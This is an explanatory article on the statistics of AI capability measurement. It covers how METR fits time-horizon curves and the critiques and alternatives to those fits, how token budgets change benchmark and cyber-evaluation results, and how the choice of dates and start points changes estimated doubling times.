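Until 3 March 2026, METR's code multiplied the log-likelihood by 10, subtracted *β*² and maximized the result, so it did not find the most probable values. Analysts normally use this kind of penalty, called regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise. Here it pulled every slope toward zero, the value at which a task's length makes no difference to success. The statistician Alexander Barry writes in the March note that this was not well motivated.

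A slope that is too shallow overstates the horizons of strong systems and understates those of weak ones. Suppose a strong system solves 80% of two-hour tasks, and the suite has few tasks that are too long for it to solve. Its 50% horizon is 8 hours with a slope of 1 and about 20 hours with a slope of 0.6. A weak system that solves 20% of two-minute tasks has a horizon of 30 seconds with the steeper slope and 12 seconds with the shallower one.

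The penalty had a much smaller effect on METR's results than in this example. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and changed those of earlier systems less. The penalty had also generally lowered 80% horizons, especially for earlier systems. Because it tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong systems and lower those of weak ones, it would have made growth look slightly too fast. METR's confidence intervals could not have revealed the mistake, because METR used the same penalty when fitting every resample of the data.

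### Why a few easy failures flatten the curve

Maximum likelihood penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The penalty for each result is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the curve gave it. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 50% adds a penalty of 0.69, while a failure on a task with a predicted rate of 99.9% adds 6.9, ten times as much.

The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on short tasks. For a system with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, it predicts about one failure in 720 attempts at a one-minute task. Actual systems fail easy tasks more often than that. Lowering the slope to 0.6 raises the predicted rate to about one failure in 50, so each failure counts much less against the fit. The fitted curve is therefore shallower, even if it describes the longer tasks worse. METR's suite has no tasks over 30 hours, so for a strong system there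 is little data to keep the predicted success rate on very long tasks from rising.

Barry tested this by changing every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, then fitting the curve again. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. These figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9.

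A measure of capability shouldn't fall when a system solves more tasks. Only Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped substantially, which Barry attributes to the system's position at the edge of the suite. The 66 shortest tasks may not be the cause, since leaving them out changed horizons by less than 10%. Anyone with task-level results can run the same test in minutes. A large drop would show that the horizon depends heavily on tasks far easier than the ones it is supposed to describe.

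### Barry's alternative curves

Barry then tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. He wanted to see how much the horizons could change, so he spent little time tuning each one and warned that some might contain mistakes.

The simplest alternative gives all systems the same slope, so one system's failures on easy tasks can hardly flatten its own curve. Barry arrived at it while considering how to penalize the slopes. He thought it made more sense to pull each slope toward the average than toward zero. Predictions for held-out tasks kept improving as he strengthened the penalty, and at the limit all the slopes are equal.

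Barry also tried a reliability ceiling, which multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995. Even the easiest task then has at least a 1 in 200 predicted chance of failure, and no single failure can add more than 5.3 to the fit's penalty. The 0.995 figure is loosely based on research into how often people make mistakes on trivial tasks. In another version, he kept the ceiling and treated a system's repeated attempts at a task as related, so that eight failures at one task count for less than one failure at each of eight tasks.

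A curve with thicker tails gives more probability to failures on very easy tasks and successes on very hard ones. Barry used the Cauchy curve, 1/2 + arctan(*x*)/π, where *x* measures how far a task is below the system's horizon. The Cauchy and logistic curves both reach 80% when *x* is about 1.4. At *x* = 7, though, the logistic predicts about one failure in 1,100 attempts and the Cauchy predicts one in 22.

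The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. It assumes that the system can fail at any moment during a task, with a risk that can rise or fall as the task goes on. If the risk is constant, a 50% horizon of 60 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. This curve is similar to a logistic curve with a slope of 1 on short tasks, but the two differ considerably on long ones. For four-hour tasks, the Weibull curve predicts a 6% success rate, while the logistic curve predicts 20%.

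Two of the alternatives change how the fit penalizes errors by minimizing the squared difference between predicted and actual success rates, one with a logistic curve and the other with a Cauchy curve. A failure on a task with a predicted 99.9% chance of success then adds four times as much to the loss as a failure at 50%, compared with ten times as much under maximum likelihood.

The remaining four methods are non-parametric, meaning they don't assume a formula for the curve. The simplest is a rolling average of the success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. Barry also used local regression, which fits a short straight line around each length, and two methods that allow any shape as long as success never rises with length. These methods avoid the problem with easy tasks, but they can't estimate a horizon beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

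Opus 4.6's time horizon varies across all these methods by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Other systems' horizons generally vary less. The table shows four of the curves, with horizons calculated from the rounded figures in Barry's note.

| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes |
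| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes |
| Logistic with shared slope | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes |

The shared slope changes the horizon estimates most, in the direction that the test with easy tasks would suggest. The reasonable alternatives generally lower the 50% horizons of recent systems, by up to 35%, and often raise the 80% horizons, by up to 100%. The curves seem to disagree partly because the task lengths are noisy. After Barry corrected for that noise, the four 50% horizons in the table were all between 6.8 and 7.9 hours.

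The choice of curve still matters less than the choice of tasks. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which easily contains every figure in the table. Barry also considers the mix of tasks the main source of uncertainty. But drawing a different sample of tasks can move the estimate either way, whereas most of the alternative curves move it down. The 12-hour estimate is therefore toward the top of what reasonable curves give, which readers can't learn from the estimate and its wide interval alone.

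### Using held-out tasks to compare curves

An analyst can compare curves by cross-validation, which tests how well each curve predicts results that weren't used to fit it. Barry left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to a system's other results and predicted the system's success on the missing family. He left out whole families because fitting a curve to even one task in a family gives it an unfair advantage in predicting the rest.

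The shared-slope logistic predicted best by squared error and by likelihood. Estimating a separate slope for each system apparently adds more noise than information. Local regression, the Weibull curve and most other logistic versions had similar scores. Nguyen and Fithian later compared the shared slope with METR's separate slopes on 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and the shared slope did better on 11.

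An independent analysis, *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, favours isotonic regression, a more flexible method that finds the best-fitting curve that never rises with task length. It reports that isotonic regression had a squared error 8% lower than the logistic's on held-out data, but an advantage of only 2% by likelihood. Isotonic regression was not among the leading methods in Barry's comparison. How an analyst splits the data can affect such results, because a curve that fits individual task families closely will score better when similar tasks appear in both the training and held-out data.

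Cross-validation also tests a curve only at the task lengths the suite covers. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR has human timings for only five of them. Two curves can predict the results on those tasks about equally well and still reach 50% success at task lengths several hours apart. The best argument for using the shared slope for Opus 4.6 is the slope's performance across the whole suite. That argument holds only if the slope that suits other systems also suits Opus 4.6.

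### A curve with a flat stretch

All the logistic versions assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used METR's results for 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on human time.

Nguyen and Fithian's Model 1 replaces the logarithm of task length in the logistic formula with a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces. The spline can be steep in some places and flat in others, but it can't fall. All systems share the spline and the slope, so each system adds only one parameter, its ability. Barry had also tried splines, but they didn't outperform the shared-slope logistic. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because he fitted a separate spline for each system.

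Model 2 uses item response theory and gives each task its own latent difficulty. That difficulty is the sum of the spline's value for the task's length, an effect shared by the task's family, and an effect specific to the task. Model 2 also estimates how similar a system's repeated runs at the same task are, which Barry set by hand in his version. It calculates the success rate at a given length by averaging over the range of difficulties that tasks of that length can have.

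Nguyen and Fithian tested the models on held-out families. Besides squared error and likelihood, they used a score that measures the accuracy of the horizon itself. At the 80% level, a failure on a task shorter than the estimated horizon adds a penalty of 0.8, and a success on a longer task adds 0.2. The total penalty is lowest when the horizon is at the task length where the success rate passes through 80%, because the two kinds of error balance there. They applied this score at 50% and at 80%, which made four measures in all, and calculated each measure with three ways of weighting tasks. Both models scored better than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 combinations.

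The improvement comes largely from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For most individual systems, the difference is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The three curves are nearly identical for the strongest systems, so comparing them doesn't settle the disagreement over Opus 4.6.

They show that the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In METR's suite, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI system than one that takes 3 minutes. The overhead that inflates the recorded times of short tasks may contribute to this, but Nguyen and Fithian do not test that explanation.

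Because of the flat stretch, equal multiples of the horizon don't represent equal gains in ability. Suppose difficulty rises by only 0.2 units with each doubling of task length in the flat stretch, from 2 to 30 minutes, and by one unit per doubling elsewhere. Outside the stretch, a system that gains one unit of ability doubles its horizon. The same gain would carry it across the entire stretch, because the almost four doublings from 2 to 30 minutes add less than 0.8 units of difficulty. This is why Nguyen and Fithian consider an increase from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

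They suggest showing success rates at several fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, next to the horizons. A system with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar success rates at every length. Judged by horizons alone, the stronger system would seem almost four times as capable.

### What the flat stretch means for METR's chart

Some of the new horizons fall outside METR's original confidence intervals, but this doesn't show that METR's chart is badly wrong for systems in the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities from Model 2 without converting them into minutes, and rescaled them to match METR's chart. The rescaled abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996, and were closer to them than Model 2's own horizons were.

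A system's ability estimate draws on its results for every task, so a flat stretch in one part of the range hardly affects it. METR's straight-line formula then converts that ability into minutes without accounting for the flat stretch. Equal steps on METR's published chart therefore correspond fairly well to equal steps in ability. The minutes are less reliable, and "8 minutes" for a GPT-4-era system may not be the task length it solves half the time. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if the relationship is bent, METR's numbers should not be called time horizons, though they may still be good measures of ability.

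The agreement shows that the bend in the curve makes little difference to estimates of ability. That could change as METR adds longer tasks, because the curve may have another flat or unusually steep stretch beyond 30 hours, and fitting a straight line would not reveal it. The agreement doesn't independently confirm METR's results, since both analyses use the same runs and Nguyen and Fithian chose the rescaling that gave the closest match.

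*How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 post by shash42, makes the broader criticism that the curve itself produces METR's exponential trend. It argues that with a logistic curve, a new system that solves one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend. The argument has some merit, because the lengths of METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so solving a few more tends to multiply the horizon by a similar factor each time. But the choice of curve doesn't determine how many more tasks the next system will solve, or when its developer will release it. Nguyen and Fithian describe the exponential growth as an empirical finding and do not challenge it.

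### Typical tasks and randomly drawn tasks

An 80% horizon of one hour can mean either that a system succeeds in 80% of attempts at a one-hour task of typical difficulty, or that it has an 80% chance of solving a randomly chosen one-hour task. Suppose one-hour tasks come in three equally common kinds, and a system solves 99% of the easy ones, 80% of the typical ones and 20% of the hard ones. Its success rate on a random one-hour task is 66%, so its 80% horizon is one hour for typical tasks but shorter for random ones.

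The gap arises because an easy task can raise an 80% success rate by at most 20 points, while a hard one can lower it by up to 80. At 50%, the rate can rise or fall by the same amount, so the two definitions agree as long as easy and hard tasks balance.

Tasks of similar length do differ this much in practice. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, it also looked at the system's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

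Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's results with a model that estimates this spread in difficulty. He found that a sizeable share of tasks were as hard for AI as typical tasks about 22 times as long. He concluded that METR was reporting horizons for typical tasks, and that at 80% success these horizons were roughly ten times too long for random tasks. METR staff replied in the comments, and one compared the figures for the newest system then in the data, which he took to be Claude Opus 4.5.

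| 80% horizon, in minutes | Typical task (Moss) | METR's figure | Random task (Moss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 | 15 | 0.8 |
| Newest system, probably Opus 4.5 | 110 | 42 | 5 |

If METR were reporting horizons for typical tasks, its figure should have been near 110 minutes. The METR employee explained that the method never calculates a typical difficulty for each length. When METR fits the logistic curve, the results around one hour include every attempt at every task of about that length, easy or hard. This spread in difficulty makes the curve shallower and shortens the 80% horizon, much as averaging over random tasks would.

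Moss accepted that he had been wrong to describe METR's horizon as one for typical tasks. He doubted that it was a horizon for random tasks either, because calculating one in a model like his requires explicitly averaging over the spread in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR answered that only models that estimate the spread separately need this averaging. Nguyen and Fithian's Model 2 is one such model, and it includes the averaging.

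We can check the tenfold claim against Barry's non-parametric fits, because a local average of real attempts directly estimates success on random tasks of a given length. For Opus 4.6, the figures in METR's March note imply an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes with local regression, compared with 70 for the logistic curve. If the logistic figure were ten times too long for random tasks, the local estimate should have been around 7 minutes. Local regression uses half the data for each estimate, so it could blur a modest difference, but probably not one that large. The result supports METR's reading of its own method, though it concerns a newer system than the one in the thread.

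The statistician suspected that Moss's figure for random tasks was so low because of how Moss had treated tasks whose lengths were expert estimates. His own model was similar, and he agreed that the random-task definition was the right one, yet his 80% horizons for recent leading systems were about twice as long as METR's. Moss had combined the estimated tasks with timed tasks when measuring the spread in difficulty, so errors in the estimates looked like real differences between tasks. The statistician had kept the two groups apart and used only the timed tasks to calculate horizons.

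Moss agreed that this could explain the gap. He had treated the human times as exact because METR's public data give only an average for each task, and he expected that allowing for errors in those times would bring his two horizons closer together. He added that with only one figure per task, the answer would depend mostly on the analyst's starting assumptions, which he thought was already true of 80% horizons in general.

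## Varying the time and computing power allowed

The curves in METR's analysis relate success to task length, but each pass or failure also depends on when the evaluator stopped the run. A system that needs 20 million tokens for a task will fail it under a limit of 10 million, so a success rate means little without the limit used. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI systems, gives an example of a complete claim. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cybersecurity tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite.

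### Units of budget and ways to match them

Wall-clock time runs from start to finish, including every wait for a program or server. Active working time leaves out waits and breaks, which matters for people who leave an experiment running overnight. Token counts don't depend on server speed, but an agent rereads its earlier work at each step, so its total can be many times the number of tokens it writes. Measuring in money allows comparisons between people and machines, but the result changes whenever a developer changes its prices. Attempts count fresh starts or submitted answers, however much time or computing power each one uses.

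Evaluators publish limits in different units, so the limits have to be converted before they can be compared. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) converts published limits to tokens by counting how many tokens its own runs had used when each limit would have stopped them. A 3.3-hour limit on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, came to about 7.3 million tokens, and a 250-step limit on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, came to about 16 million.

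An analyst who compares two systems, or a system and a person, also has to decide what to hold equal.

| Comparison | Question | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Equal time | Who gets further before a deadline? | One side may cost far more, or run many copies at once |
| Equal cost | Who achieves more for the money? | One side may take much longer, and prices change |
| Each side at its best | What can each achieve when the budget hardly matters? | How much each side spent |

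METR's time horizons are closest to the last of these, because METR checks after its runs whether the system had enough tokens.

### When the leader depends on the budget

RE-Bench (Wijk et al., 2024) is a well-known example of a benchmark on which the ranking of AI systems and human experts reverses with the time budget. It consists of seven machine learning research tasks that METR also uses in its suite. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts with a two-hour budget, but the humans scored twice as high as the AI systems with 32 hours.

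People held that lead over AI systems from 2024. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists later results on the same tasks, with success rates of 9% for the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 nearly always matches the average score of people who worked for about eight hours. The table gives only passes and failures and no budgets, so it can't show whether people would still pull ahead with 32 hours.

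Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) kept the 32-hour budget but split it into 16 two-hour attempts at each of five RE-Bench tasks. Google DeepMind ran each task 24 times, repeatedly drew 16 of those runs and took the highest score in each draw. It used the average instead for one task, because the agent can't see its score on that task and so couldn't have picked its best attempt. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as Gemini 2.5 models on two of the five tasks, but its overall score was still well below the level that triggers a closer risk assessment.

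The 32 hours could be split into four eight-hour runs instead of sixteen two-hour runs. McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed number of tokens in different ways and found that running several shorter attempts helped most on exam and medical questions, and least on tasks where the agent works in a persistent computer environment. RE-Bench tasks use such an environment, so four longer runs might give a different score. Google DeepMind's conclusion would be better supported if it held for both splits.

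The ranking of AI systems can also change with the budget. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points to a METR chart on which OpenAI's o1 does better than its successors o3 and GPT-5 at small token budgets.

If each doubling of the budget adds a fixed number of percentage points, it is easy to calculate where two curves cross. Suppose an old system solves 30% of tasks with 1 million tokens and gains 3 points per doubling, while a new one starts at 20% and gains 7. After *d* doublings the new system leads by

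(20 + 7*d*) − (30 + 3*d*) = 4*d* − 10

The two systems score the same at about 5.7 million tokens, which is 2.5 doublings from 1 million. The new system is 10 points behind with 1 million tokens and 10 points ahead with 32 million. Both results are correct, but the new system is better only above about 5.7 million tokens.

### How much a larger budget adds

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with budgets at or above the levels evaluators typically use. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget was raised above the typical level. The last column gives each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, which makes the rows comparable.

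| Benchmark | Tokens, typical to largest | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

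TerminalBench scores rose by 1.3 points when the token budget rose by only 37%. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, so the small gain doesn't show that more tokens hardly help. HealthBench gained less than 1.3 points from a budget more than 600 times as large, so the extra tokens did little there. These are averages over the six models, and the gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems.

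The starting budget can change the main finding as much as the choice of model. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues describe the same benchmarks as having little room for improvement, because their comparison starts from the larger budgets in the table.

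The number of attempts allowed is also part of the budget. McFadyen and colleagues let each system submit up to 999 answers in a run and counted the task as solved if any of them was right. In half the runs, they told the system whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with this feedback and by 9 without it. Neither figure describes ordinary use, because a user who doesn't know the right answer can't pick it out from the wrong ones. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

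Longer runs also have to be compared with starting again. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured the quality of agents' solutions at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens using Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If all attempts are independent, the best of ten beats a single further attempt with those same odds, because each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best. Making repeated fresh attempts and keeping the best therefore gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. The agents kept improving throughout, but past a certain point each tenfold increase added less than the one before. Once an agent gains fewer than 400 points per tenfold increase, the extra tokens would be better used on fresh attempts, provided someone can identify the best solution.

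Budgets matter most when evaluators compare generations of models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks on all of the five benchmarks and on AISI's cyber tasks, but used significantly fewer tokens per solved task on only four of these six. The token comparison could be unfair to newer models because they solve harder tasks, but restricting it to tasks that every model could solve left the overall pattern unchanged.

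### Token budgets in AISI's cyber tests

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published tests with unusually high token limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised success rates by roughly the same number of percentage points. An attacker could afford the larger limit, since a run cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

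AISI gives the example of a system that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If a developer had promised extra safeguards at a 20% success rate, the system would meet that threshold only with the larger budget.

AISI's time horizons depend heavily on the token budget. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the leading systems' 80% horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14, and one recent model's from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Comparing last year's result for the leading systems at the smaller budget with this year's at the larger one would show a sevenfold rise even if the systems were equally capable.

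Keeping the budget fixed avoids this mistake but can hide real growth. AISI finds that agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, so a fixed limit first cuts off the longest tasks, which newer systems would otherwise be starting to solve. Across the past year's models, AISI's trend in horizons is about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, which would make the doubling time more than a third shorter.

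The 14-hour figure and the steeper trend are less certain than the direction of the effect. The longest task in AISI's suite in May took 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon requires extending the fitted curve beyond the data. AISI also wrote in May that without the 2.5-million limit, success rates were too high for it to calculate horizons. Even with the limit, the suite is barely difficult enough to compare systems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview still solved all six tasks of eight hours or longer on every attempt.

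AISI's simulated network attacks leave more room for improvement. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no system completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no system had done before. AISI had reported in April that the earlier version was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so a larger budget might well have raised its success rate.

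That earlier version completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder. The budget was the same, so it doesn't explain the rise from 3 to 6, but chance might. Two equally capable systems with nine successes between them in 10 attempts each would differ by at least three successes about 37% of the time. Chance might also explain the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

AISI's results therefore support the claim that cyber capability is growing at either budget, but the level and pace depend heavily on which budget the analyst chooses. For a risk assessment, the analyst should choose the budget based on the attacker being considered. McFadyen and colleagues note that large budgets show what well-funded groups could do, while small ones show what everyone else could do.

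AISI also describes a measure from Irregular called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a system succeeds 5% of the time at $1 per attempt, 30% at $5 and 32% at $10. Its cost per success is then $20, about $17 and about $31, respectively. AISI suggests looking for the budget where this figure is lowest, to limit wasted spending. But an attacker who needs only one success on a valuable target might pay more, so that budget isn't necessarily the right one for judging risk.

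### Whether higher spending explains recent progress

Ord argues that if newer systems do better partly because evaluators spend more on each run, a rising time horizon may be less informative about what is affordable. METR told him that it runs systems until their performance levels off, without worrying much about overspending, so its total costs don't show how much spending a given horizon requires. He instead used a METR chart that plots time horizons against spending.

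Ord divides the cost of a task at a system's horizon by the time the task takes a person, which gives an hourly cost comparable to a wage. On the chart, a human engineer costs about $120 an hour. At their cheapest points, AI systems range from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Hourly costs rise steeply as a system approaches its limit. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, so the cost per task rises about 25-fold, from roughly $10 to $240, while the time a person needs less than triples.

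Systems with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord finds moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending drives part of METR's trend. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) summarizes his companion post, which attributes most of the recent gains in reasoning to using more computing power each time a model runs.

Ord lists several weaknesses in his analysis. The chart covers few models, and the prices of some OpenAI systems, which were among the most expensive, were only METR's estimates. His method may also overstate hourly costs. If the budget on the chart is a limit for every task, it has to cover the longest tasks a system solves, many of which are longer than its horizon. Dividing that limit by the horizon would then give a higher hourly cost than that of a typical task at the horizon.

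Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more because tasks are larger from spending more relative to what a person would cost. Suppose an AI system spends $3 on a one-hour task and its successor spends $24 on an eight-hour one. At $120 an hour, a person would cost $120 and $960, so both systems cost 2.5% of the human price, and spending rose eightfold only because the task is larger. If the successor had spent $240, or 25% of the human price, there would be much less room to increase spending before it cost as much as a person. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 didn't depend on such a rise in relative cost, but it illustrates the idea with made-up data and doesn't test it.

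Epoch AI's reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), accepts that harder tasks often need more steps and can be expensive at first, but disputes that they stay expensive. To solve about 27% of FrontierMath, o4-mini needed around 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, overall, the cost of reaching a given capability level falls five- to tenfold a year.

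It warns that the figure may be too high for practical work, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Zhu estimates that the price of constant capability falls much more slowly, between 1.4-fold and 2.4-fold a year. But Zhu used prices per token, which don't reflect the savings when a newer model needs fewer tokens.

Epoch AI also questions Ord's estimate of what developers gain from reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. On an OpenAI chart for o1, using 100 times as much computing power to answer questions raised a mathematics score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, about half the gain. Ord infers that reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much computing power (100 × 100) to match the larger gain. Epoch AI replies that the chart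 has few points and no numbers on its horizontal axis, and that better training methods have probably improved the returns since.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) supports part of each position. It finds that developers achieved much of the recent progress on benchmarks only by using more expensive models, and that the price of a given level of performance has fallen very quickly. Both can be true because Ord looks at the newest capability when it first appears, while Epoch AI follows an older capability as it gets cheaper. To test whether spending drives METR's trend, an analyst could cap spending on each task at a fixed share of what it costs to have a human do it, recalculate every system's horizon and see whether growth slows.

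Another test is to allow almost no computing power for reasoning. A model that has to answer at once, without writing out any steps, is limited to what it can work out in a single pass through its network. Epoch AI notes that the ability to solve problems this way also appears to be growing exponentially, and that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the cause. If so, larger reasoning budgets can't explain all recent progress.

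A trend measured without written reasoning can be much slower than METR's without contradicting it. METR's systems can write out their reasoning, use tools and correct mistakes, so their time horizons grow both when each step improves and when they learn to make good use of more steps. A test without written reasoning captures only the first kind of improvement. The difference between the two trends would not isolate the effect of using more computing power, because a system can also learn to use the same number of steps better.

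### Reporting results at several budgets

An analyst can usually get a whole curve of success rate against budget from one set of runs by giving every system the largest feasible budget and recording when it first solves each task.

1. Report success at three or more budgets, spaced by equal multiples, such as 2 million, 10 million and 50 million tokens. Give the number of attempts and say what feedback the system received. Results at smaller budgets may be too low if they come from cutting long runs short. Ord notes that some systems hold back their answer until the last available moment, so they might have answered earlier if told that the budget was smaller.

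2. Compare the systems at each budget, and mark any point where the order changes. If the curves cross, state the range of budgets over which each system leads. Choose the headline budget for its relevance to the decision, ideally before seeing the results.

3. Check whether performance was still rising at the largest budget. McFadyen and colleagues subtract the score at half the largest budget from the score at the full budget, then divide by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. A rise from 40% to 46% over the last doubling is a rate of 20 points per tenfold increase. If the curve is still rising, report the final score as a lower bound for that set-up.

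McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat if it rises by less than 1 point per tenfold increase. With 71 cyber tasks run five times each (355 runs), two late successes are enough to exceed that rate. With 12 FrontierMath problems, also run five times each, one is enough. An analyst should therefore report the number of late successes and an interval for the rate, because a finding that the curve is still rising may depend on a single run.

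## Varying the dates and models used to fit a trend

A horizon or success rate describes one system on one budget. To measure how fast AI is improving, an analyst plots the results of many systems against calendar dates and fits a line. METR plots the logarithm of each horizon, so steady doubling appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The analyst must choose which date to give each system, which systems to include, when the line starts, whether it may bend and what shape it has. In METR's data, changing the start date alone can cut the estimated doubling time by more than half.

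### Dating the systems and choosing which to include

Most analysts fit trends using models' release dates. Test dates would be misleading because evaluators often return to old systems. For example, METR re-estimated two versions of GPT-4 for its January 2026 suite, and plotting them at their test dates would flatten the trend line.

A release date depends partly on when a developer decides to publish. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the card appeared on 7 April. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, came out on 5 February. If an analyst dated Mythos Preview by first internal use and Opus 4.6 by release, the gap would shrink from 61 days to 19, and growth between the two would look more than three times as fast. Using the same kind of date for both models avoids this mistake, but developers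 seldom publish the dates of internal use.

Unreleased models have no release date. METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic covered three such models, and The Indian Express reports that their training ended between July and October. Suppose a model normally comes out two months after its training ends. An analyst who dated released models by release and unreleased ones by the end of training would count twelve months of progress between a released model and an unreleased one as ten, and growth would look 20% faster.

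METR fits its trend to systems that were the most capable when they were released, which was true of 11 of the 14 in its January suite. This is a sensible way to measure how fast the best systems improve, because a line fitted to all systems would also reflect how many small, cheap models developers released.

However, counting only record-setters raises the whole trend line, because lucky measurements can raise the record but unlucky ones can't lower it. If independent errors typically change a horizon by a factor of 1.5, the highest measured horizon among four equally capable systems will be about 1.5 times the true one. The line also becomes steeper if later systems are more numerous or harder to measure. Both conditions are plausible for METR's data, although the systems METR tests attempt the same tasks, so their errors are not fully independent.

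The record also depends on which systems evaluators test. METR had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3 when it last updated its list in May 2026, and it warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models.

### Three start dates, three doubling times

METR's January 2026 update gives a doubling time for each of three start dates. The last two columns of the table are calculated from METR's figures and are not forecasts.

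| Systems released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 320 minutes to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 2.7 years |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 1.2 years |

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in that update, and METR counts 167 working hours as a month of full-time work. That month is 31.3 times as long as the horizon, or just under five doublings. Counting from the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon would reach a month in July 2028, September 2027 or February 2027.

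Errors in the starting horizon matter much less than the choice of start date. METR's March 2026 correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, and starting 20% lower adds only one to two months. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. With the doubling time since 2023, the low end gives 2.1 years and the high end gives 1.4, a narrower range than the three start dates give.

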